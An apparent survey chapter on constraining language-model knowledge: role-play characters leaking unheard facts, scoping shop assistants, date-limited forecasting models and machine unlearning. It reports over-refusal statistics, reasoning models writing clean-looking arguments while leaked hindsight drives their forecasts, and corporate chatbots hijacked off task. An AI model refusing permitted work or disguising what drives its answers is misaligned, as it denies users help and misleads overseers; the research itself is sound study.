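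Good behaviour sometimes depended on details of the prompt that should not matter. Zhang used two formats, which differed in their instructions, character description, layout of the scene record and final question. With one format, Google's Gemma-4-31B never revealed unheard speech. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record, the model's net use rose from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a new set of scenes. For Qwen3.8-27B, changing the character description raised net use from 9 to 68 points.

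Two proprietary models were also sensitive to format. Changing all four features raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four models stayed at or below 1. A developer who tests a character in one format can't assume it will keep its secrets in a different one.

Reasoning before the reply made little difference for foreign speech in seven open-weight models, changing net use by less than one point. It reduced net use for inaudible speech by 8.5 points, but almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B improved from 73 to 18. More reasoning also reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's net use from 26.0 to 3.0 points when the prompt listed the character's languages.

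Delaying the question did not help either. Zhang tested four open-weight models with four neutral exchanges before the companion asked about the secret. Net use was still between 51 and 71 points, depending on how the information was hidden, and for foreign speech it had risen from 43 to 58. The secret stayed in the prompt, so the models did not have to remember it. Leaked facts also affected what characters did. When characters had to choose between two places to search, moving the hidden object to one of them made characters 49 to 63 points more likely to choose that place.

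Zhang attributes the leaks to models having learned from fiction, where narrators translate foreign speech for the reader and report things that characters fail to notice. Consistent with this, the models leaked only about 6 points less when they wrote the character's line as the scene's author than when they played the character. However, Zhang did not examine the models' activations, so this explanation remains a guess.

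The scenes are also artificial. Zhang generated them from templates and hid one fact in each, taken from a list of 12 objects and 12 places. In a long story with many characters, the boundary might be harder to track, or a single secret less conspicuous. The proprietary models only had to answer a direct question about what someone had said, which is probably when the need for discretion is most obvious.

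### Giving the model only what the character knows

A game that records what each character perceives can build the prompt from that record. In Zhang's version, called the character view, the model receives a full account of each event the character perceived. For other events, it receives only what was observable, such as that Alex appeared to put something away. With the character view, average net use across the 11 open-weight models fell from 60.7 points to zero, and the characters reported permitted information as often as before. Deleting the hidden events also stopped the leaks, but characters then mentioned the observable part in only 32 percent of replies, compared with 100 percent under the character view.

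Asking the model to do the filtering is less reliable. One prompt told it to list what the character could perceive and understand before replying. This reduced net use by 65 percent on average, but six of the models listed inaudible speech as heard in 39 to 93 percent of cases. A filter that rewrote the scene for the character often removed permitted information too. For example, Qwen3.8-27B replaced a remark with a statement that someone had said something in Japanese, even when the character spoke Japanese.

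Novels don't have such a record, so the system in *Staying In Character* creates one. A language model divides the book into scenes, extracts facts and tags each with the characters who could know it, because they were there or because the fact was public in their world or organisation. The researchers then check the tags against the book. They tested the system on eight novels, including *Dracula* and *Treasure Island*, with GPT-5 mini playing the characters. On questions the character should refuse, the model was right 81.2 percent of the time. Without the restriction to tagged facts, this fell to 49.8 percent.

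Ordinary retrieval, which searches the whole book for relevant passages, scored 10.0 percent on these questions, compared with 38.2 percent for a model with no retrieval. Giving a model more facts about the story makes it worse at judging what the character can say. The test favours the tagged system somewhat, because the system uses the same judgments about what each character could know that determine which questions should get a refusal.

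This filtering does not affect knowledge stored in the model's weights, but a developer can warn the model or check its reply. *RoleRAG* (Wang, Leung and Shen, 2025) uses a language model to identify things in the question that the character could not know, such as Apollo 11 for an ancient figure, and tells the role-playing model why they are out of scope. This is similar to asking *CHARM*'s awareness question first.

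RoleFact, which Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, designed for characters from films and plays, checks the reply. The model drafts an answer and splits it into individual statements. A statement stays if passages from the script support it. Otherwise the model judges m times whether the storyline supports the statement, and keeps it only if it says yes k times, with

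k/m ≥ t

The researchers set the threshold t to 0.6. The model then rewrites the answer without the rejected statements. In one test, someone asked Anakin Skywalker of *Star Wars* how his friendship with Spock, from *Star Trek*, had influenced him. The ordinary system described Spock as a wise mentor, while RoleFact denied any connection with Spock.

With GPT-3.5, the share of statements that the script supported rose from 61 to 72 percent on such misleading questions. In interviews set at a particular point in the story, statements that revealed later events fell from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies. Sadeq and colleagues found that relying only on the script, though stricter, made the answers less informative. The model's own knowledge also helped it get the story right. When the researchers hid the names in the prompt to make that knowledge harder to use, the share of supported statements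 fell from 72 to 56 percent. The drawback of using this knowledge is that the model judges whether a statement is true of the story, not whether the character knows it yet, so a first-year Harry Potter can still state a fact from a later film.

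## Restricting an assistant to its task

A model acting as a shop's assistant has an easier task than one playing Harry Potter, because the developer has already decided which requests it should answer. It doesn't have to work out what a character could know, and it can decline to write a Python program without pretending not to know how.

Commercial assistants often fail even at this. In March 2026, developers noticed that Pepper, which takes orders for the restaurant chain Chipotle, also answered coding questions and wrote Python. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, one developer connected Pepper to a coding tool to let people program for free, and Chipotle then changed its product to prevent this. CX Foundation (2026) reported that users were getting similar help that month from Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The Information's *Corporate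 Chatbots Gone Wild* describes someone getting the assistant on Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany.

### Stating the problem

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, a study from IBM that they revised in November 2025, compared the main ways to scope a model. The developer starts with two sets of example requests. Accept queries, x_a, belong to the permitted tasks, and reject queries, x_r, belong to other tasks. The model f, with weights θ, turns a request into a reply, and a judge g scores the reply 1 if it is a refusal and 0 if it is not. The developer looks for a change to the weights, Δ, that makes

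E[g(f_θ+Δ(x_a))] as small as possible and E[g(f_θ+Δ(x_r))] as large as possible,

where E is the average over requests. The model should also do the permitted tasks as well as before.

No developer can list everything users might ask, so the model must also refuse kinds of request that appear in neither set. For example, a model that has learned to refuse requests for summaries and stories should also refuse to write a recipe.

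Yunis and colleagues took most of their requests from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks. They used eight categories, including sentiment analysis (such as deciding whether a film review is positive), summarisation, and working out the result of a described function. They added maths word problems and a set of general requests. Except when varying the amount of data, they trained on 2,048 accept and 2,048 reject prompts, and they tested on 256 new prompts from each category. The models were Mistral-7B, IBM's Granite-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

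### The methods

The simplest method is to name the permitted task in the system prompt and instruct the model to answer anything else with "I cannot answer that." The other methods keep this prompt and add training.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a chosen reply, which is the correct answer for accept queries and always "I cannot answer that" for reject queries. IDK tuning works the same way but with a reply that claims ignorance.

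Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on two replies to each request, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). For an accept query, Yunis and colleagues preferred the correct answer to "I cannot answer that", and for a reject query they preferred the refusal to the correct answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

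L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to request x, π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the answer, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1 and to 0.41 with β at 0.5. A higher β therefore lets the model reach the same loss while staying closer to the original. DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

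Yunis and colleagues trained a probe, a small neural network that decides whether to accept or reject a request, without changing the language model's weights. To form the probe's input, they averaged the activations at each layer over the whole request and joined the averages into one list.

Circuit breakers change the activations themselves. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed them to stop harmful replies, and Yunis and colleagues applied them to irrelevant requests. Write h(x) for the original model's activations at certain layers and h′(x) for those of the model in training. The loss has two terms:

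L_accept = ‖h(x_a) − h′(x_a)‖²

L_reject = max(0, cos(h(x_r), h′(x_r)))

The first term penalises any change in the activations for accept queries. The second is the cosine similarity between the old and new activations for reject queries, which starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the two are orthogonal. This term is floored at zero, so the loss falls no further if the new activations point the opposite way. Zou and colleagues put all the weight on the second term at first and weighted the two terms equally by the end.

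A model with its activations turned in this way often can't form a sentence. When asked to write a letter to its younger self, one circuit-broken model produced "words words TV, words TV" and went on repeating "TV". Yunis and colleagues counted such repetition as a rejection. It keeps the assistant from answering, but it doesn't tell the customer what the assistant is for, as a plain refusal can.

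Circuit breakers are the closest of these methods to unlearning, since Zou and colleagues developed them from the unlearning technique RMU. A developer can still recover the knowledge, though, by removing the LoRA adapters that Yunis and colleagues trained.

Circuit breakers can also be applied after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning first improves the model's answers on the permitted task. The first term of the circuit-breaker loss then keeps the activations for accept queries where fine-tuning left them, while the second changes the direction of those for reject queries. In Mistral, fine-tuning and DPO changed the activations only towards the end of the prompt, whereas circuit breakers changed them throughout. The model trained with fine-tuning and then circuit breakers showed both changes.

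### Refusing requests unlike those in training

Yunis and colleagues report most results only as charts, but they give figures for two versions of Mistral that had to accept several tasks. The first was trained to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising and classifying text, and to refuse maths problems and function results. For the second, they swapped the two groups. They then tested both versions on question answering and the general requests, which neither had been trained on. The task score runs from 0 to 1, and the refusal rates are percentages.

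| Method | Language: task score | Refuses permitted | Refuses unseen kinds | Maths: task score | Refuses permitted | Refuses unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.25 | 10 | 42 | 0.15 | 16 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1 | 28 | 0.26 | 0 | 52 |
| DPO | 0.21 | 1 | 54 | 0.23 | 1 | 78 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 10 | 79 | 0.14 | 16 | 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 7 | 54 | 0.27 | 26 | 64 |
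| Probe | – | 19 | 91 | – | 4 | 93 |

Every trained method refused at least 95 percent of new requests of the kinds it had learned to refuse, so the methods differed in how they handled kinds not seen in training. In the language version, fine-tuning did worse on these unseen kinds than the system prompt alone. The model had been trained on six kinds of task to do and only two to refuse, and it seems to have learned to refuse those two rather than everything outside the six.

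Scoping did little harm to performance on the permitted tasks. DPO had the largest drop in score, from 0.25 to 0.21, while fine-tuning raised the score because it also trained the model on correct answers. The score is rough, since for most tasks it only measures how much wording the reply shares with a reference answer. Needless refusals are a more visible drawback. The probe rejected 19 percent of permitted requests in the language version, and the two-stage method rejected 26 percent in the maths version.

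Circuit breakers, alone or after fine-tuning, generally kept the model on task better than the system prompt, fine-tuning or DPO when users tried to trick it, but no method was close to perfect.

### Which refusals to train on

The study's main finding is that the variety of reject examples affects how circuit breakers compare with fine-tuning. Yunis and colleagues made sentiment analysis the permitted task and added increasingly varied requests to the reject set, keeping the total at 2,048. Circuit breakers did better than fine-tuning when the set had few kinds of request, but fine-tuning was much stronger when it had more. This held across the three model families.

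A likely reason is that a model trained to refuse only summary requests can learn a narrow rule, since it only has to recognise a summary request. Once the reject set also includes stories, offensive comments and transcripts with gaps, it is easier for the model to learn to recognise sentiment analysis and refuse everything else. Circuit breakers have the opposite difficulty, and Yunis and colleagues suggest that it is hard to make the activations for many different kinds of request orthogonal at once.

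The figures for the two Mistral versions fit this only in part. With fine-tuning, the model refused more unseen requests when trained on six kinds of reject example than on two, but results with circuit breakers also improved and remained much better. The variety of reject examples can't explain the whole change, since the two versions also had different permitted tasks. The finding is best treated as a tendency that depends on the task.

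The variety of examples mattered more than the number, and some methods worked with as few as 128. Circuit breakers were also hard to tune, because small changes in the number of training steps could change the results greatly. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied reject examples are hard to get. For most businesses, such examples are not hard to get.

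Training examples close to the boundary also help. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) studies a finer distinction, between harmful requests about politics, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. Training that included matched pairs from either side of the boundary cut needless refusals near it from 33 to 4 percent, while correct refusals fell only from 92 to 88 percent. Training on harmful requests alone raised one model's rate of needless refusal from 2 to 74 percent on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. A shop that trains its assistant only on requests to refuse could similarly find it refusing unusual questions about orders.

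Users also drift off topic mid-conversation. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) introduced a small set of artificial dialogues in which the user tries to change the topic, and models fine-tuned on it became much better at staying on task. The artificial digressions were easier to spot than ones written by people, so training on them may not prepare a model for real users.

### Classifiers that screen requests

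A probe can serve as a gate that controls whether the model answers a request. Many products instead put a separate classifier in front of the model. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. A short call to a language model first labels each message as on-topic or off-topic, and only on-topic messages trigger a search of the archive's documentation. As a second check, the system prompt instructs the assistant to say when the documents don't contain an answer and to refer the user to the support team.

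Such a gate is only as good as its classifier. *Fence* (2026) trained a version of Google's one-billion-weight Gemma-3 to recognise off-topic messages and tested it on 154 acceptable and 46 off-topic ones. Its macro F1, which averages the scores for the two classes so that the smaller one counts equally, was 0.66, compared with 0.45 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2. Accuracy alone does not show the benefit of the training. A gate that let every message through would be right 77 percent of the time and have a macro F1 of 0.44, exactly what Gemma scored before training. The trained version was right 76 percent of the time because it caught off-topic messages but also blocked some legitimate ones. A macro F1 of 0.66 still means many mistakes of both kinds.

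### How often current assistants answer off-topic questions

Yunis and colleagues found system prompts "very insufficient", but their models had at most eight billion weights and their prompts were two sentences long. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 open-weight and six proprietary models with much fuller prompts. Its 21 assistants included one for bank customers and one for medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant may and may not do, gave sample replies and supplied a standard refusal.

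The off-topic questions were 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark. Lei and colleagues also had a Llama model rewrite each question for each assistant so that it looked on-topic but kept the same answer. The table gives the English results for a selection of models, as percentages.

| Model | Answers on-topic questions | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses disguised ones |
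|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

The benchmark combines these into one score, the harmonic mean of A, the share of on-topic questions that the assistant answers, and R, the average of its two refusal rates:

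S = 2AR / (A + R)

Each model's score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of on-topic questions it answers and the percentage of off-topic questions it refuses, so the score is low if either percentage is low. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.5 percent of on-topic questions but refused only 13.5 percent of off-topic ones, for a score of 23.8. GPT-5 scored 89.0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each scored just over 97.

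A detailed system prompt was nearly enough for the best models of 2025 on this test. Stronger models have since replaced them, but a business that answers millions of simple questions may well choose a smaller, cheaper model, for which the prompt is much less reliable. The problem is worse in models that also take images. *Steering to Say No* (2026) found that such models often refused almost no out-of-scope questions when a prompt asked them to. Shifting their activations towards refusal, as in representation editing for characters, worked better in most cases.

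Reasoning before replying did not reliably increase refusal of off-topic questions. On average, the Qwen-3 models refused 74 percent of plain off-topic questions without reasoning and 50 percent with it. But the 30-billion-parameter model refused more disguised questions when it reasoned, 93 percent compared with 24 percent without reasoning.

A reminder after the user's message worked better for some models. Lei and colleagues appended an instruction to ignore the text above and focus on the system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85.4 percent of disguised questions, up from 4.2 percent, and still answered 98.3 percent of on-topic ones. But the same reminder reduced the share of on-topic questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered from 96.7 to 56.6 percent, so a developer has to test it on the model in use.

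Answering one off-topic question can also make an assistant more likely to answer others. Llama-3.3, acting as a human resources assistant, refused 99.6 percent of plain off-topic questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53 percent right after it had answered a disguised one.

Exam questions may be easier for a bank's assistant to recognise as off-topic than a customer's passing request for a recipe. Every question in the benchmark is also either inside the assistant's task or outside it, whereas a real request can be partly both. For example, a customer with diabetes might ask a company's assistant which lunch to choose. If the assistant is allowed to describe the products but not to give medical advice, it should answer the part about the products and decline the rest.

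In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well newer models handle such requests. They wrote rules for 30 imaginary companies and generated 900 requests that each involved at least two rules, along with a list of what a good reply must include and avoid. The five models tested on single rules made mistakes in 2 to 4 percent of cases. When the same rules applied together, error rates rose to between 16 and 49 percent, with GPT-5.5 the most accurate. Typically the assistant handled part of the request correctly but either gave away something it should have withheld or withheld help that the rules allowed. The researchers also sent 90 requests of this kind to three city government chatbots in public use and judged 44 of the replies wrong. They had designed the requests to be difficult, so ordinary residents probably get wrong answers less often.

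## Asking a model to forget everything after a date

A model with a date limit usually has to answer questions as if it knew nothing of later events, whereas a shop's AI assistant can keep to its task by declining a request. The model is playing a persona with no biography or job, whose knowledge ends at a single date.

Researchers want models with no knowledge of events after a given date for two main reasons. One is to test forecasting. It can take years to find out whether a model's predictions come true, so researchers often run backtests, in which the model "predicts" events that have already happened. But a model trained on text up to 2025 may remember share prices from 2015 rather than predict them, a problem economists call lookahead bias. The other reason is to simulate people of an earlier period. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note that some behavioural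 scientists hope to recreate the shared mentality of past societies from their writings.

### Stating the date in the prompt

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested the easiest method, which is to tell the model to forget. In the first of two prompts, the researchers told the model that its memory ended on December 31 of a given year and that it must assume it had never learned anything later. In the second, they let the model reason silently but forbade it to use any later fact, event or trend. In both, they asked for only the answer.

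The test has three kinds of question. The 675 factual questions are about something that changed, such as whether people in India can use TikTok. With a 2020 cutoff, the right answer is yes, because India had not yet banned the app. Another 303 questions ask for the meaning of a word, and a model with a 2010 cutoff should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock. The remaining 689 are counterfactual. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, although the pandemic delayed them until 2021.

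GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B succeeded on about 82.5 percent of the factual questions and 70 percent of the word meanings, but on only 19.2 percent of the counterfactual questions.

The likely reason is that the Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic, whereas *CHARM*'s temporal questions name the smartphone that Shakespeare could not have known about. To answer the TikTok question, a model only has to recall the ban and its date, then give the earlier answer. For the Olympics, it has to notice that the year it remembers resulted from an event after 2018, and work out what would have happened without it. Models trained to reason before answering did much better on these counterfactual questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70 to 72 percent of them, depending on the prompt, compared with 13 to 15 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

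Some of the expected answers are debatable. When a model is asked to answer as of 2021, the expected prediction for Nvidia's share price in 2023 is "gradual growth", but a well-informed investor could have predicted something else. Even a correct answer is feigned ignorance, since the model may need to recall the pandemic to leave it out.

### Pretended and true ignorance

A forecast is usually a probability, so knowledge of later events can shift it without being visible in the answer. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in nine models, using about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 were settled before any of the models' training data ended, so the models could have read about the outcomes. The rest were settled after all the models' training data ended.

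Li and colleagues told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. On the older questions the models had to pretend not to know the outcome, and on the newer ones they really did not know it. If the pretence worked, they would do equally well on both. The measure was the Brier score,

B = (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

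Without the instruction, the models did far better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48 percent of this gap. It closed 91 percent for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage that models remember them well.

The newer questions were not much harder. Early forecasts by people on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, while the models averaged 0.11 on the older and 0.24 on the newer. Questions from the last three months of 2024 came after GPT-5.1's training data ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did, so they provide another check. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions new to both.

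The remaining gap was larger for the three reasoning models than for the six others. It was 0.086 compared with 0.064 when the models gave only a forecast, and 0.097 compared with 0.067 when they also wrote out their reasoning. Yet 98.8 percent of the reasoning models' written reasoning did not mention anything after the date limit. Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards these models both for following instructions and for being right, so they learn to write an acceptable argument for an answer they already have.

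A difference between the tasks may explain why DeepSeek-R1 still succeeded on the counterfactual questions. Reasoning may help a model identify an event it has to ignore, such as the pandemic, but do less to stop a remembered outcome from influencing the probability it assigns.

Part of the gap in Li and colleagues' test may come from background knowledge rather than remembered outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, gave five leading models questions that were all settled after the models' training ended. Four of them still did better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to human forecasts. Training data contains more background relevant to questions settled soon after training ends, and this improves forecasts even when the data doesn't include the outcomes. But Li and colleagues' instruction ruled out everything from 2023 onwards,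 including background, so the models failed to follow it either way.

### A forecast that hindsight would explain

One Metaculus question asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 1, 2024. Under the date limit, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that a lasting ceasefire within a year is rare and suggested 10 to 20 percent as a rough starting point. Its final forecast was 4 percent, and there was no ceasefire. The reasoning that Li and colleagues quote mentions no event from 2023, but it doesn't explain why the forecast was so far below the starting point.

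A formula from Zhang and Stadie shows how much hindsight could have contributed. They treat leaked knowledge as a pull on the honest forecast, P_h, towards the actual outcome, Y:

P = (1 − w)P_h + wY

Here w is the strength of the pull, from 0 for no leak to 1 for full recall. Suppose Gemini's forecast without the leak would have been 15 percent, the middle of its own range. Since Y is 0, 0.04 = (1 − w) × 0.15, which makes w about 0.73. The Brier score falls from 0.0225 to 0.0016, so a leak of this size would remove 93 percent of the error without any forbidden fact appearing in the text. In general, the share removed is w(2 − w), so even a pull of 0.5 removes 75 percent.

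The benefit is largest when the outcome is a surprise. If the ceasefire had happened, an honest forecast of 15 percent would have scored 0.72. A pull of 0.5 would have raised the forecast to 57.5 percent and cut the score to 0.18.

A single forecast can't prove hindsight, since a well-informed person in December 2022 might have had good reasons to say 4 percent. Li and colleagues contrast this case with a question about whether there would be a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by January 1, 2025. A model put the chance at 45 percent, and the ceasefire did happen. They count that forecast as true ignorance, but the model's reasoning cited a report from November 2024, so it isn't a clear example. The pattern across all the questions is stronger evidence.

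Zhang and Stadie also produced the effect deliberately. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents about forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. With 64 documents per question, the copy trained with the outcomes scored 0.063 better. Even one document per question improved the score by about 0.01.

### Recalling the limit before answering

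Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to strengthen the date limit by making the model write two short sentences before its answer. They used the first prompt from *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* and added these steps:

1. In self-recall, the model states its own limit, for example that its knowledge ends on December 31, 2004.
2. In question-recall, the model mentions relevant events or facts with their years, or states that there were none before the limit.
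3. The model then gives its answer.

One question asks when YouTube launched its Partner Program, with a knowledge cutoff of 2005. With the original prompt, a model answered 2007. With both recall steps, it wrote that its information ended in 2004 and that the program had not launched before 2005, then chose "Never launched". The benchmark counts this as correct, although a person in 2004 would not have known what YouTube was.

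The table shows how often three models chose the right answer to counterfactual questions, in percent.

| Model | Date limit only | With step-by-step reasoning | With both recall steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 25.1 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

The recall steps eliminated 22 to 32 percent of the failures. GPT-4o's starting score is much higher than in the earlier study because Asai and colleagues used a different answer format and kept only questions that every model could answer without a date limit. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning hurts because it brings up later facts. On the YouTube question, the model recounted the company's history up to 2007 and then gave that year as its answer.

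Asai and colleagues also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoff dates from zero to nine years before the event. The recall steps raised its average success rate from 72.0 to 89.5 percent. But the right answer was always "No", so a model that had just become more likely to say "No" would also have improved. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't guarantee true forgetting, and they did not test it on probability forecasts.

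### Training only on text from before the date

Developers can instead leave later text out of the training data, as some do with dangerous material. The model then really doesn't know about later events, so no prompt has to tell it to ignore them. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a family of chat models this way for economic research, each with its own cutoff date. They describe the results as a conservative lower bound on how accurately a model can forecast, because the models could not have seen the outcomes in training. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a similar series with a separate model for each year.

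Other projects use much earlier cutoffs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, trained on text published between 1700 and 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and also describes Ranke-4B, a 2025 family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

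Luo and colleagues compared several of these models on school science questions and on their knowledge of historical events. The figures are percentages, and guessing would score about 25% on the science questions.

| Model | Weights | Text ends | Science questions | Knows events before the cutoff | Knows events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8 | 53.3 | 0.9 |
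| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4 | – | – |

The low figures in the last column are encouraging, but a model with little knowledge of events before its cutoff would also reveal little about later ones. The two models with the most knowledge of history also leak the most information about events after the cutoff.

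Some later information gets into the training data because archives misdate text or because old books contain modern introductions and footnotes. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The current version has learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a long-running series that the library catalogue dated by its first year.

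The shortage of clean text limits these models' abilities. TypewriterLM's whole collection contains only 54 billion fragments of text. Old books also have to be scanned, and Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30 percent as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of talkie on modern web text, which scored higher than talkie on average in standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference.

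Teaching such a model to hold a conversation can introduce modern knowledge or style. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but had a modern Claude model grade the replies, and one version of talkie began to answer in modern-style lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter, taking replies from old documents and allowing only words from the source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler filter, in which a modern model removes training examples that mention real people, events or dates.

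A model that really knows nothing about a subject can still learn some of it from its prompt. When Levine and colleagues showed talkie a few Python functions, it wrote some correct one-line programs. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. A Beethoven model built this way would start out knowing nothing about programming, but a user could teach it a little.

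General ability matters more than real ignorance for simulating people of the past. Underwood and colleagues built a test of 866 questions from texts published between 1831 and 1930. Talkie did best among the open-weight models at assigning higher probability to authentic period answers than to false or anachronistic ones. But when the models wrote their own passages to suit a given period and author, GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 out of 100 and talkie 32.9. A classifier that estimates when a text was written dated GPT-6 Astra's answers 4 years too late on average and talkie's nearly 13 years too late. Talkie was trained on text from the whole century, which does not by itself teach a model to tell one decade from another. The modern models still exaggerated, using too many "thees" and "thous" and making women overly pious.

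Forecasting researchers can use a weaker model that really doesn't know the outcome as a control. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked about economic growth at that time. Models trained only on text from before the date scored up to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because they had general expectations about different eras. A modern model that scores 0.64 on this test may therefore remember nothing about the outcome. Most of the modern models outscored the date-limited ones on the same questions, which is much stronger evidence that they remembered which years had strong growth.

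## Deleting training data with a guarantee: SISA and Descent-to-Delete

Developers of date-limited models can leave out unwanted text before training, but a company that receives a request to delete someone's records usually has a finished model. It wants the model it would have had without those records but doesn't want to pay for a new training run. Some methods can do this with a mathematical guarantee. They work well for small, simple models, but so far they cover only part of what a language model learns.

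### Deletion by subtraction

Cao and Yang (2015) introduced the term "machine unlearning" in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* and gave reasons for it besides privacy. Unlearning can remove false examples that an attacker may have slipped into a security system's training data, and it can remove stray data that spoils recommendations. For example, a member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the lab member kept getting news about the show even after he deleted the search record.

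Their method suits models that can be computed from a small number of sums over the training data. A simple spam filter, for example, may store how many spam messages it has seen and how many of them contained each word. To delete a message, the developer subtracts it from these counts and recalculates the filter. This is exact unlearning, because the result is the same as if the filter had been retrained without the message. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining took over a day and unlearning took less than a second.

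Neural networks do not reduce to such sums. Each update to the weights depends on the current weights, and therefore on every earlier update. A training record thus affects how the model learns from everything that follows it, and nobody has an efficient way to calculate the record's total contribution and subtract it.

### SISA: shards, slices and checkpoints

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, dealt with this by limiting in advance how far a record's influence can spread. Their method is SISA, short for Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training. It works as follows:

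1. The developer divides the training records at random into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. A separate model trains on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
3. The developer divides each shard into slices. The shard's model trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, then on slices 1 to 3, and so on. The developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, before adding each new slice.
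4. When the system has to classify something, every model makes a prediction and the majority wins.

To delete a record, the developer finds its shard and slice, loads the last checkpoint saved before training on that slice, and retrains from there without the record. The other models were not trained on the record, so they stay as they are.

Suppose a company has a million records in 20 shards of 50,000. Without SISA, one deletion means retraining on 999,999 records. With SISA it means retraining one model on 49,999, a twentieth of the work. Slices reduce this further, by an amount that depends on where the record was. If it was in the last slice, only the final stage of training has to run again, but if it was in the first, the whole shard does. With r slices, the average cost of a deletion is at most

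2/3 + 1/(3r)

of the cost of training the shard. For 50 slices that is about 67 percent, so one deletion costs as much as training on some 33,700 records, or about a thirtieth of full retraining. More slices would barely help, because the share never falls below two thirds. They would also take up more storage, and this company already has to keep 1,000 checkpoints.

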